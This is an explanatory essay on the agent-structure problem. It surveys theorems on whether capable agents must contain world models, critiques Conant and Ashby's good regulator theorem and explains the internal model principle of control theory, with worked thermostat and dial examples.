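# The agent-structure problem: must systems that reliably achieve goals contain world models, search or goals?

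## The question and the terms it needs

The agent-structure problem is the open question of whether a system that reliably achieves goals across many environments must have a particular internal structure. The usual candidates are a model of the world, a search over possible actions, and a stored goal. An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Dovetail, a group that does mathematical research on agents, calls the positive answer a "pre-formal conjecture" in *Agent structure problem*. The conjecture is that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one, but nobody has yet stated this precisely enough to prove or refute it. Researchers know much more about world models than about search or goals. Since 2024, several theorems have shown that how an environment works can be inferred from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent.

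### Three thermostats

Take the task of keeping a room at 20 degrees, and three controllers that do it.

One controller is a lookup table, written in advance, that lists whether the heater should be on or off for every possible sequence of temperature readings. It only has to find the right row. Another follows a reflex rule that turns the heater on if the current reading is below 20 and off otherwise. The third is a planner that holds an estimate of how fast the room warms and cools. It predicts the temperature a minute ahead with the heater on and with it off, then chooses the setting whose predicted temperature is closer to 20.

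Suppose the thermometer shows whole degrees, and the room gains one degree a minute with the heater on and loses one with it off. At 19 the planner predicts 20 with the heater on and 18 with it off, so it switches the heater on. At 21 it predicts 22 or 20 and switches the heater off. At 20 the two predictions are equally bad, and the planner is programmed to break ties by saving fuel, so it leaves the heater off. The reflex rule behaves in exactly the same way, and if the table's author filled it in by copying either of the others, nobody could work out which of the three controllers was installed from even a year of the room's logs.

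*Behaviour* here means a system's actions as a function of its observations. Mathematically, a function is a set of input-output pairs, as *Behavior versus structure* points out, and the set contains no information about how a system produces the outputs. *Structure* is the mechanism that produces them. Quicksort and bubblesort, for example, are two procedures for sorting a list that return the same result through different steps. Every function that a computer can calculate has infinitely many programs that calculate it.

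Behaviour alone does not determine the mechanism that produces it. A reader commenting on *When does external behaviour imply interal structure* gives the example of a box with a red button and a wire that carries current while someone holds the button down. The box could contain a simple switch, but the button could equally send a radio signal to a nearby receiver, where a second circuit does some calculation and signals the box to close its own circuit. The post's author replies that an observer can collect more than inputs and outputs, such as the delay before the current starts or the size and running time of a program, and that this information narrows the possibilities.

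Some tests narrow the possible mechanisms even if we ignore the program's size and speed. For example, a reflex rule with no memory fails a task that requires repeating the last number shown. Other tests narrow them very little. Winning a racing game doesn't show whether a program tracked the other cars and planned ahead or only reacted well.

### Why the inside matters

A system's mechanism matters in untested cases. Suppose an electrician rewires the room so that "on" now runs a cooling unit. At 19 degrees the reflex rule switches on, the room drops to 18, and the rule keeps the unit on permanently. The table does whatever its author wrote in the row for "on, then a degree colder", which a year of normal operation never uses. The planner recovers if it revises its estimates from the readings; if its estimates are fixed, it keeps cooling the room just as the reflex rule does. Anyone who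 knows the mechanism can predict these outcomes beforehand, but they can't be predicted from the logs alone.

*Behavior versus structure* makes the stronger claim that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, including on untested inputs. The planner with fixed estimates shows why this needs qualifying. An observer can use a system's structure to predict how it will act, but whether it will act well in a new situation also depends on whether its model still fits.

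People who work on the question today mostly have machine-learning systems in mind, which developers train until they reach a certain score and whose internal workings are hard to interpret. Dovetail argues that if good behaviour implies agent structure, an observer could put a bound on how agentic a system is without examining its internals. If it does not, some systems could perform reliably across a wide range of environments without being agents, and these might be safer to build. The safety argument depends on Dovetail's assumption that agents are the more dangerous kind of AI system.

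### Three structures, three arguments

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that agent structure has three parts. A world model starts out uninformed and is updated with observations. A planning module finds candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. A representation of the agent's values is used to choose among those outcomes. The planning thermostat has a simple version of each part. Its warming and cooling rates are its world model, it plans by comparing "on" with "off", and the number 20 represents its values.

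World models, search and goals can occur separately, so an argument for one is not an argument for the others. A weather-forecasting program has a detailed model but does not search over actions or pursue a goal. A thermostat that tries "on" for a minute, then "off" for a minute, and keeps whichever worked better is searching, but it searches in the room itself, without a model of the room. *Selection Theorems* lists as separate questions whether an agent has a world model, whether it has a goal, and whether it searches within its model or directly in the world. The title refers to results showing that anything that passes a given test of performance must have a given internal property. The essay predicts that most such theorems will settle one narrow aspect of an agent and assume others.

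Several of the recent theorems assume that the agent receives its goal from outside, as an instruction. Such a theorem may reveal much about the agent's model of the world, but it cannot show that the agent has a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplied the goal.

### A room with two states

The theorems share a small vocabulary, and a cruder version of the room is enough to introduce it. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on. At any moment it is in some *state*, here either cold or warm. The agent has a set of *actions*, here heater on or heater off. The *transition probabilities* give, for each state and action, the probability of each next state. Say they are these:

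| State now | Action | Chance of warm next | Chance of cold next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold | On | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cold | Off | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Warm | On | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Warm | Off | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes, or the probability of each action, after each history of observations. For a heater, "on when cold, off when warm" is a policy, and so is "on with 90% probability, whatever happens". A policy doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the actions, so a lookup table, a reflex rule and a planner that behave identically after every history have the same policy.

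*Regret* measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy on a task. Suppose the room is cold and the task is to have it warm at the next step. The best policy switches the heater on and succeeds with probability 0.8. Without the heater, the probability is 0.2. An agent that switches it on nine times in ten therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), a paper on what low regret forces an agent to represent, defines regret as 1 minus the ratio of the agent's success probability to the best policy's. This agent's regret is 1 − 0.74/0.8 = 0.075, and that of an agent that never uses the heater is 0.75. An agent with zero regret can still fail, since even the best policy leaves the room cold one time in five.

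A *goal-conditioned agent* takes a goal as an input and chooses actions for that goal. In either state of this room, a good agent switches the heater on if the goal is "warm next" and off if the goal is "cold next". An agent can therefore achieve zero regret on both goals by storing four actions, one for each pair of state and goal.

That leaves *world model*, on which usage varies widely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to models that predict how an environment changes, to video generators and to learned simulators, and adds that a model need not reproduce every detail of reality, only what its purpose requires. The theorems need something narrower. For Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, a world model is any approximation of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. For the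 room, that means estimates of the four chances of warmth. Estimates of 0.75, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.55 make a world model with an error of at most 0.05. A record of which state the room is in now does not qualify, however accurate, because it predicts nothing. (A causal model, which also says which variables influence which, asks for more.)

### Recoverable from behaviour, or a working part

An outsider who can give goals to the agent with four stored answers and watch its actions, but cannot look inside it, learns that the heater makes warmth more likely and not much else. The same four answers would be best if the chance of warming a cold room were 0.3 instead of 0.8, so the outsider cannot recover the transition probabilities from this behaviour.

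Suppose the goals are more demanding. The agent must turn the heater on in a cold room ten separate times, and before it begins it must bet that the room will warm up on either at most *k* of the ten attempts or more than *k*. It achieves the goal if it makes all ten attempts and the bet comes true. If the true chance of warming is 0.8 on each attempt, the room warms more than seven times with probability 0.68 and more than eight times with probability 0.38. So an agent with zero regret bets "more" when *k* is 7 and "at most" when *k* is 8. The outsider tries each value of *k*, sees the bet switch between 7 and 8, and infers that the chance of warming is between about 0.74 and 0.84, because only then is it right to switch there. More attempts would narrow the range.

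Something is *recoverable from behaviour* if an outsider can compute it by seeing only how the policy responds to queries. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) describes the procedure as querying the agent with various goals, inspecting its actions, and computing an estimate of the environment. Richens et al. and Nayebi both build their proofs on either-or choices of the kind in the example.

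The recovered number need not exist inside the agent. A lookup table could have produced all those bets with eleven stored entries ("more" for *k* from 0 to 7 and "at most" for *k* from 8 to 10) and a rule to heat the room when it is cold and let it cool when it is warm. The outsider would recover the same range from this table as from a planner that stores the figure 0.8 and calculates the odds for each bet.

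The planner and the table respond differently to internal changes. Changing the planner's 0.8 to 0.3 shifts all its bets together, so that it now chooses "at most" from *k* = 3 upwards, as would be right for a room that warms three times in ten. No single entry in the table has this effect, because changing one row changes only one bet. In the planner, the estimate is *a working part of the system*, meaning that the system uses it to compute its actions and that changing it changes them accordingly. The table does not use such an estimate, though whoever filled it in may have.

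Richens and colleagues prove that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, and they explicitly draw no conclusion about whether the agent uses it, for planning or otherwise. The word "contain" in their title therefore has a weaker meaning than a casual reader might suppose. The result is still substantial, because it implies that the choices of any agent that meets their standard of performance, however it is built, reveal the dynamics of its environment.

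### What a theorem has to specify

The claim that capable agents must contain a certain structure has no definite meaning until its author specifies the class of environments, the standard of performance, and what counts as containing that structure.

If the class of environments is too simple, a trivial program reliably achieves the goal. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* considers mazes without loops, where the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the exit without anything anyone would call agency. More varied environments can require more. *When does external behaviour imply interal structure* describes an environment in which two buttons move a number up and down, but which button does which differs from run to run. A program of reasonable size that brings the number to the same value every time must find out what each button does and remember it. After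 that, a reflex rule is enough, so the task requires the program to remember one fact about the world, but nothing like continuous planning.

The standard of performance covers which tasks the agent faces and how close to the best it must come, and it can be strict about one and lax about the other. Richens and colleagues require the agent to stay within a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on every goal up to a certain length, so failing completely on even one achievable goal violates the condition. Nayebi requires only low average regret over a family of goals, which is closer to how engineers score real systems. He also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes situations its goals never test. For example, the four stored answers were perfect for one-step goals but contained almost no information about the room.

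A system may count as containing a structure if the structure can be recovered, as in the betting example, or if the system's memory meets some condition. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), for example, the environments differ in some hidden respect and the agent is not told which one it is in, so anything it knows about the difference must be in its memory of its own experience. A stricter definition could require a distinct component that the system consults when it acts.

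The main theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. Under these conditions, an agent that performs within a fixed fraction of the best possible on all goals up to a given length contains a world model, in the sense that an outsider can compute the transition probabilities from its policy to within a stated error. The theorem does not cover a robot that cannot see round corners, or a single game of chess, where captured pieces do not come back and most positions cannot be reached again.

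The same exercise is not yet possible for the general agent-structure conjecture. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* introduces symbols for a class of environments, a measure of performance and a degree of agent structure. The degree of agent structure runs from 0, perhaps for a lookup table, to 1 for an ideal agent. The paper does not define this quantity, and says that without such definitions there is no conjecture to prove.

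## The good regulator theorem of 1970 and what it proves

The idea that reliable control requires a model was only an intuition until Conant and Ashby (1970) presented it as a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They noted that engineers regarded making a model as one of many ways to control a complicated system, and they wanted to show that it was compulsory. If it was, someone designing traffic control for an airport could begin by modelling the traffic without worrying that the work might be useless, and neuroscientists would know that the brain, as a regulator of its owner's survival, must model its environment.

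The theorem is correct and its proof is short, but it establishes much less than the title claims. Conant and Ashby prove that a regulator takes one fixed action in each state of the system if it makes the outcome as predictable as it can and never randomises unnecessarily. They call such a regulator a model because its action is a function of the system's state.

### System, regulator and outcome

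The theorem has three variables. *S* is the state of the system under control, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. *R* is the action of the regulator, which controls the system. *Z* is the outcome, which depends on the action and the state through a fixed rule, Z = ψ(R, S). The regulator's policy, p(r | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits. Wind, light and the angle of the bird's flight are disturbances.

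A dial with positions 0, 1 and 2 is easier to calculate with. Something outside the regulator's control moves the dial to position S, and all three positions are equally likely. The regulator then turns it R clicks further, where R is 0, 1 or 2, and one click past 2 brings the dial back to 0. The final position is Z = (S + R) mod 3, the remainder when S + R is divided by 3.

Conant and Ashby begin with the intuitive idea that a good regulator keeps the outcome within some set of good outcomes, G, whatever the disturbance. They then mention two other criteria, that the outcomes have a small root-mean-square on some numerical scale or that they have low entropy. They use entropy in the theorem because it still makes sense when outcomes can be sorted into kinds but not measured, as with the species of fish in a trawler's net.

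Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The formula is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where the sum runs over every outcome z with positive probability. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. Two equally likely outcomes give an entropy of 1 bit, and three give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the entropy of the dial's final position if the regulator never touches it. In the theorem, a regulator is *optimal* if no other policy would give a lower H(Z).

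### The proof

The main step is a lemma stating that if a policy achieves the minimum entropy, all the actions it ever uses in a given state lead to the same outcome.

Suppose this were false for some optimal policy. Then in some state s the regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes takes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the total probabilities of z₁ and z₂ across all states, labelled so that p₁ ≥ p₂. If the regulator instead uses r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less in state s, and changes nothing else, p₁ rises by some small amount δ, p₂ falls by δ, and the probabilities of all other outcomes stay the same. Differentiating the entropy formula shows that H(Z) changes at the rate log₂[(p₂ − δ)/(p₁ + δ)] as δ grows. The fraction is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. This contradicts the assumption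 that the original policy had the lowest possible entropy.

The dial illustrates the lemma. Suppose a regulator turns the dial to 0 from positions 1 and 2, but from position 0 it tosses a coin to decide whether to leave the dial there or move it to 1. The dial ends at 0 with probability 5/6 and at 1 with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Always leaving the dial at 0 when it starts there lowers the entropy to zero. Always moving it from 0 to 1 raises the entropy to 0.92 bits, because that shifts probability towards the rarer outcome.

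By the lemma, if an optimal regulator varies its action in some state, the outcome stays the same. So we can pick any one of the actions it uses there and have it always take that one, without changing H(Z). Doing this in every state gives an optimal regulator with one action per state. Its policy is a function h from states to actions, R = h(S), which is what Conant and Ashby set out to prove. They call this the simplest optimal regulator and describe it as a model because "the regulator's actions are merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

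To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby assumed that every optimal policy produces the same outcome probabilities. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that this assumption is unnecessary, and the argument above doesn't use it. The last step is close to a definition, since a "simple" regulator here means one that doesn't randomise. Most of the mathematics is in the lemma, which is about entropy and doesn't involve models.

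### A regulator whose actions mirror the system

On the dial, zero entropy requires the same final position from every start. Exactly three policies achieve this:

| Policy | R when S = 0 | R when S = 1 | R when S = 2 | Final position | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End at 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | always 0 | 0 |
| End at 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | always 1 | 0 |
| End at 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | always 2 | 0 |
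| Never turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1.58 |

Each of the three optimal policies uses a different action in each state, so R is a one-to-one function of S. Anyone who knows the policy and sees the regulator turn the dial two clicks can work out where the dial started. This is the most favourable kind of case for Conant and Ashby, because each action corresponds to exactly one state.

Even so, the mirror contains very little information about how the dial works. The rule ψ has nine entries, one for each pair of state and action, and the policy "end at 0" relies on only three of them. However we change the other six, the policy is still optimal, because entropy can't be lower than zero. There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to fill in those six entries, so an outsider who knows that the regulator is optimal and that the dial always ends at 0 still can't tell which of 729 environments it is in.

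The function h is therefore much less than a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues. Their agent has to succeed at many goals, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator has one fixed task, which it can perform with a three-row table.

### A regulator that ignores the system

If the dial also has a reset button that returns it to 0 from any position, a regulator that always presses the button achieves zero entropy. It uses no randomness, and its action is a function of the state, since h assigns "press the button" to 0, 1 and 2. It therefore satisfies the theorem and counts as a model of the dial. But the action carries no information about S because it is the same wherever the dial starts, and the regulator would work just as well if it could not sense the dial's position.

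The policy "end at 0" from the table is still optimal on the new dial, but the theorem doesn't favour it over the button, because neither policy randomises. By most other definitions of simplicity, pressing one button is simpler than turning the dial by an amount that depends on its position, so taking the demand for simplicity more seriously would lead us away from the regulator that mirrors the system.

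Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives a similar case with a golf ball. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter, so a putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's position only in the sense that a constant is a function of anything. Thobani argues that Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is far too permissive. He suggests that a system has a genuine model only if it uses the model's variables to make predictions about the target that help guide the system's behaviour. This is close to the requirement that a model be a working part of the system.

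Conant and Ashby knew their definition of a model was a weak point. They begin with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which is obviously a model, and move through maps of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains to subway maps that preserve only the connections. They find no natural boundary between models and other things. They also concede that adjusting the definitions could make nearly any claim true, including the one in their title. They thought their own definition described a case worth stating, but the reset button example suggests that it also includes things nobody would want to call models.

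### What the title adds

The abstract of the 1970 paper describes any maximally successful and simple regulator as "isomorphic" to the system. In ordinary mathematical usage, an isomorphism is one-to-one, so distinct states stay distinct. The theorem establishes only a function, which can map several states to one or, as with the reset button, map all of them to one.

The word "every" in the title is also too strong. Conant and Ashby remark after the proof that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the 1970 paper doesn't quite show what its title states, even in its own terms. They credit earlier blog posts with noticing this, including one by the mathematician John Baez in 2016. Baez couldn't find a clear statement of the theorem's hypotheses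 and conclusion in the paper, so he proved his own guess at what the theorem was.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The complaint is mainly about structure. Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables or workings from some information about it, but the theorem implies at most that the regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the state and then chosen an action based on it. A regulator that never works out the state can have exactly the same policy.

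Many readers have taken the paper's title literally. Thobani lists work by psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists that cites the theorem as evidence or even proof that good control requires an internal model, including a 2020 paper of advice for new graduate students in robot learning. Seligman, Railton and colleagues used it in 2013 to argue that the brain must build a model of its surroundings, meaning one that can simulate possible futures. The proof does not require the regulator to simulate anything. The strong reading persists. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) attributes to Conant and Ashby the view that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system, and builds on it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects using the theorem to argue for machine consciousness but fully accepts that regulation requires an internal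 model.

### Perfect information and low entropy

Even with a weaker title, the proof would still rely on two choices in the set-up that are hard to defend as general features of control.

The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information. In the paper's opening diagram, disturbances affect both the system and the regulator, as when the hunter feels the wind. The proof then works with p(r | s), a policy that can depend on the exact state of the system. Wentworth objects that these are different problems and that Conant and Ashby never mention the switch. The difference matters because the interesting part of modelling is usually inferring a hidden state from partial evidence, and a regulator that receives the state directly has nothing to infer. A regulator that outputs whatever state it receives is a function of the state, so by the theorem's definition it counts as a model, however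 complex the system is.

The other is that a regulator can minimize entropy and still fail. The three optimal policies on the dial always end at 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so all have zero entropy. If only position 0 is good, two of these "good regulators" fail every time.

The entropy criterion can favour failure over the best available policy. Suppose a house in winter has a heater that works nine days in ten, and S records whether it works today. Switching it on every day gives a warm house with probability 0.9 and a cold one with probability 0.1, an entropy of 0.47 bits. Leaving it off every day gives a cold house with certainty, an entropy of zero, so by Conant and Ashby's criterion the regulator that never heats the house is better. Thobani reports a reviewer's more charitable suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part of regulation was confining outcomes to a narrow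 range, and that where the range should lie was a matter of choice. This fits the dial, where one can aim for any position equally well, but not the house, where the only way to be certain of the temperature is to leave it cold.

It is also unclear which real devices the theorem covers. A reader commenting on Harwood's post argues that the theorem leaves out ordinary control systems, because its regulator never finds out what Z was, time plays no part, and the outcome has no effect on the system's next state. A room thermostat, by contrast, reads the temperature it has just influenced and corrects it, without modelling or learning anything. Harwood replies that one can imagine the set-up repeating at every time step, but he accepts that it is a toy model and that he can't offer a practical example that meets all the objections.

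Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to an error after it has occurred, as a thermostat does, from those that respond to its cause. When ice-cold air blows past a cow, for example, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because its skin senses the cold and its nervous system reacts before the blood cools. They considered correcting errors afterwards primitive, since some error must occur before the regulator can act, and they concentrated on regulators that respond to causes. The theorem is therefore weakest for devices like thermostats, which are the regulators most people think of first. *From Maps to Metabolism* nevertheless uses a thermostat as its example of something that contains a model "in the relevant sense".

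*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) acknowledges that the spirit of the 1970 paper has inspired many researchers and treats its idea of a model as an important point of reference. But it considers the theorem itself of little immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

### What survives

The core of the result still holds, in a more general form. Harwood drops the assumption of perfect information, so his regulator receives an observation X that may reveal only part of the state. The outcome may also depend partly on chance, even when the state and the action are both fixed.

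On the dial, suppose the regulator learns only whether the starting position is 0. If it isn't, the regulator can't distinguish 1 from 2, so the dial ends in one of two positions whatever it does, each with probability 1/3. Say it doesn't move the dial in that case, so the dial ends at 1 or 2. When the start is 0, every action has a certain outcome, so the actions are equally good if this case is considered separately, but they lead to different overall entropies. Leaving the dial at 0 makes all three final positions equally likely, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Moving it to 1 or 2 gives that position a probability of 2/3 and lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits, the lowest possible.

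The best response to one observation therefore depends on the responses to the others. Wentworth had noticed this interdependence and was unsure whether the theorem would hold for entropy once the regulator's information was incomplete. Harwood proves that it does. His proof uses the fact that a mixture of two different probability distributions always has a higher entropy than the average of their entropies, weighted by their shares of the mixture. So if, after some observation, a regulator randomises between two actions with different effects on the outcome, always taking the better one would give a strictly lower entropy.

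The same reasoning applies when two observations imply the same probabilities for the hidden state. A good regulator, meaning one that minimises entropy and has no unnecessary complexity, responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves like a regulator that calculates the probability of each state and acts on those probabilities alone.

Harwood, writing with the agent-structure problem in mind, notes that his version and the original both concern the relation between a regulator's inputs and its outputs, and that they constrain its internal structure only by requiring that it can produce that relation. A table with one row per observation satisfies his theorem as well as any device that estimates probabilities, and in some environments every row would contain the same action.

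Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* is more generous to the 1970 paper. The essay accompanies the paper in a collection of the founding papers of complexity science, and considers it in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory. Crutchfield sees today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics, with Conant and Ashby among its forerunners. That view of the paper's place in history can be right even if the claim in its title is wrong. Conant and Ashby asked what success at control implies about the controller, and they asked it precisely enough for others to see where their answer fell short.

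Later researchers have tried to derive a more substantial model by changing the theorem's set-up. Control theorists did so in 1976 with the internal model principle, which applies to regulators that must keep cancelling a disturbance. Wentworth's repair of the theorem gives the regulator information in two stages, so that it has to remember something. Virgo and colleagues redefine a model as something an observer can attribute to the regulator, and allow that it may be trivial.

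## The internal model principle and machines without models

Conant and Ashby's regulator acted once on a state it could see. The internal model principle covers the harder task of exactly cancelling a disturbance that never goes away. Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, studied feedback controllers, which act on the measured error between a system's actual and desired states. If such a controller removes the error completely, and still does so when the controlled system's parameters change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. It need not contain a description of the rest of the system.

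### Cancelling a constant disturbance

Suppose the sun is heating a room, and let x be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm. Its rate of change, x', is

x' = −x + u + d

The term −x is the room's own tendency to drift back to the right temperature. The air conditioner's effect is u, which is negative when it cools. The disturbance d is the sunlight, with a constant value of 1. Without control, the room settles at x = 1, where x' = 0.

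A proportional controller cools in proportion to the error. With u = −9x, the equation becomes x' = −10x + 1, and the room settles at x = 0.1. Raising the gain (the multiplier on x) from 9 to 99 cuts the error to 0.01, but no gain brings it to zero, because at x = 0 the air conditioner would switch off and the sun would warm the room again. A high gain also amplifies thermometer errors.

An integral controller adds a stored number z that grows while the room is too warm and shrinks while it is too cold. With z' = 9x and u = −9x − z, the stored number stops changing only when x = 0, and x then stays at zero only if z = d. If x and z both start at zero, x rises to about 0.08 and then falls back toward zero, while z climbs to 0.59 after one unit of time and 0.99 after five. It settles at 1, the value of the disturbance, although the controller never measures the sunlight.

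A third controller sets u = −1 and ignores the thermometer. It also achieves zero error, but only while the sunlight is exactly 1 and the air conditioner works exactly as expected:

| Controller | Final error, d = 1 | Final error, d = 1.2 | Final error, d = 1 and cooling at 90% strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed: u = −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Proportional: u = −9x | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Integral: u = −9x − z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

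In the last column, z settles at 1.11 instead of 1. So the integrator holds the amount of cooling that cancels the disturbance, which equals the disturbance only when the air conditioner is at full strength.

The fixed controller shows why the principle needs its condition about changing parameters. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* gives an even simpler example, a system that outputs zero for every input. It regulates perfectly and contains no model.

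Feedback of the error alone reduces the final error only with a high gain. Adding an internal model removes the final error with a moderate gain. According to Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, engineers already understood both methods by the 1930s, thanks to research at the Bell Telephone Laboratories. Most industrial controllers use integral control, as Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulation without calibration*. The 1970s results extended the idea from constant disturbances to any disturbance that a linear process can generate.

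### Why exact cancellation needs a copy

Suppose a controller must hold x at zero against a constant disturbance d, and its only input is x. Once x has stayed at exactly zero for some time, the controller must output −d to keep it there, but its input is zero whether d is 1 or 2. A controller without memory would give the same output in both cases and be wrong in at least one, so some internal state z must differ between them. This state must also hold its value while the input is zero, so it obeys z' = 0. The equation d' = 0 generates every constant disturbance, so the controller contains a copy of the generator.

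Now suppose the sunlight varies as sin t. To cancel it, the controller must produce −sin t while its input is zero, and it must also be able to cancel a wave of the same frequency with any other amplitude or phase. An integrator can't do this, because its output stays constant when its input is zero. The integral controller leaves the temperature swinging by about 0.08 degrees either way, only a little less than the 0.10 under proportional control. An oscillator can replace the integrator, storing two numbers that obey w₁' = w₂ + 9x and w₂' = −w₁. If the controller then sets u = −9x − w₁, the error goes to zero. With x = 0, the oscillator swings forever at the frequency of the disturbance.

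The controller doesn't need a copy of the process behind a disturbance that fades by itself. In the general form given by *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), the controller must contain all the unstable dynamics of the process that generates the signals, where "unstable" includes any dynamics that persist.

Wonham's 2018 version uses only sets and functions, with no differential equations. He assumes that the whole system, wherever it starts, eventually settles at zero error, where the state of the disturbance process determines the state of the whole system. He also assumes that the controller responds only to error, so it runs by itself while the error is zero, and that different states of the disturbance process correspond to different states of the controller. From this he proves that the controller's own dynamics are a one-to-one copy of the disturbance process. A second result,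 which assumes less, is that if perfect regulation survives a rich enough range of parameter changes, the controller must both use error feedback and contain the copy. Wonham compares the controller to Mark Twain's river pilot, who steers by the shape of the river in his head rather than the one he sees.

This is a much stronger conclusion than Conant and Ashby's. The integrator is a working part of the controller, since resetting z from 1 to 0.3 immediately changes the cooling, and the room warms until z recovers. But it is not a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because it does not predict how the environment responds to actions. In Wonham's set-up the controller does not affect the disturbance process, so that process has no response to predict. The integral controller also does not store how fast the room cools.

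*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a blog post replying to Wentworth's work on the good regulator theorem, makes the same distinction. According to the post, a controller has to model only the signal that matters for the error, so the principle is compatible with model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trial and error without learning to predict its environment. The author is unsure how interesting the theorem is, since the proof shows that one sense of "containing a model" is equivalent to another.

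### The price of exactness

Sepulchre and colleagues regard integral control as the principle's clearest success and doubt how widely the rest of it can be applied in practice. An integrator needs no calibration, because every constant disturbance obeys the same equation, but an oscillator has to match the disturbance's frequency exactly. If the oscillator in the sunlit room keeps its frequency of 1 while the sunlight varies at 1.1, an error of about 0.02 remains, a fifth of what proportional control leaves. An imperfect copy can therefore still be useful, but the principle doesn't apply to controllers that reduce the error without eliminating it.

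Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question two assumptions behind the abstract version. The first is that the controller runs by itself once the error is zero. This fails if there is noise and the target includes a margin for error, because the controller has to keep reacting to stay inside the margin. The second is that, when the system is on target, each state of the disturbance process corresponds to exactly one state of the entire system. They find this hard to motivate. Without it, they can still prove that the controller has a model, but it is a model of the whole closed system, including the controller itself. They add that "model" here means a mapping between two systems that a designer or theorist draws from outside.

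### Adaptation in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards nutrients, a behaviour called chemotaxis. When the nutrient concentration around it jumps to a new level and stays there, its receptors' activity changes briefly and then returns to its resting level. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that this lets the cell respond to further changes over a wide range of concentrations. Yi and colleagues traced the return to resting level to integral feedback. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, the integrator is the slow chemical modification of the receptors by two enzymes, one that adds methyl groups and one that removes them.

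Sontag works through a small model of the process with two variables, the concentrations of receptors with and without bound nutrient. The output y is the difference between the receptors' resting activity and their actual activity. Binding moves a receptor from one group to the other, so it doesn't change the total, B. The binding terms therefore cancel when the two equations are added, which leaves B' = y. At a constant nutrient level, the cell settles into a steady state where B stops changing, so y must be zero.

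The integrator in this model is a sum of two concentrations, so it can't be found in either kind of receptor alone. Similarly, Sontag's general theorem shows that a subsystem able to generate all the input signals appears after a suitable change of variables. The theorem replaces the condition about changing parameters with a requirement that the output reflect sudden changes in the input. A copy that appears only after a change of variables can still be real, but it need not be a separate part of the system.

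*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells and that nearly perfect adaptation may be good enough. A cell that only nearly returns to its resting level could be doing what the proportional controller does, without an integrator.

### Robots that use the world as their model

While control theorists worked out what a perfect regulator must contain, some roboticists removed models from their machines. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices unsupervised. In the usual design at the time, one unit built a description of the surroundings from the sensors, another used it to plan, and a third carried out the plan. Brooks instead built his robots from activities that run side by side, each connected directly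 to the world through sensing and action. One activity keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. No central description passes between them. He argued that explicit models are a hindrance at this level of intelligence, and that it is better to use the world as its own model, since a robot can look again whenever it needs to know something.

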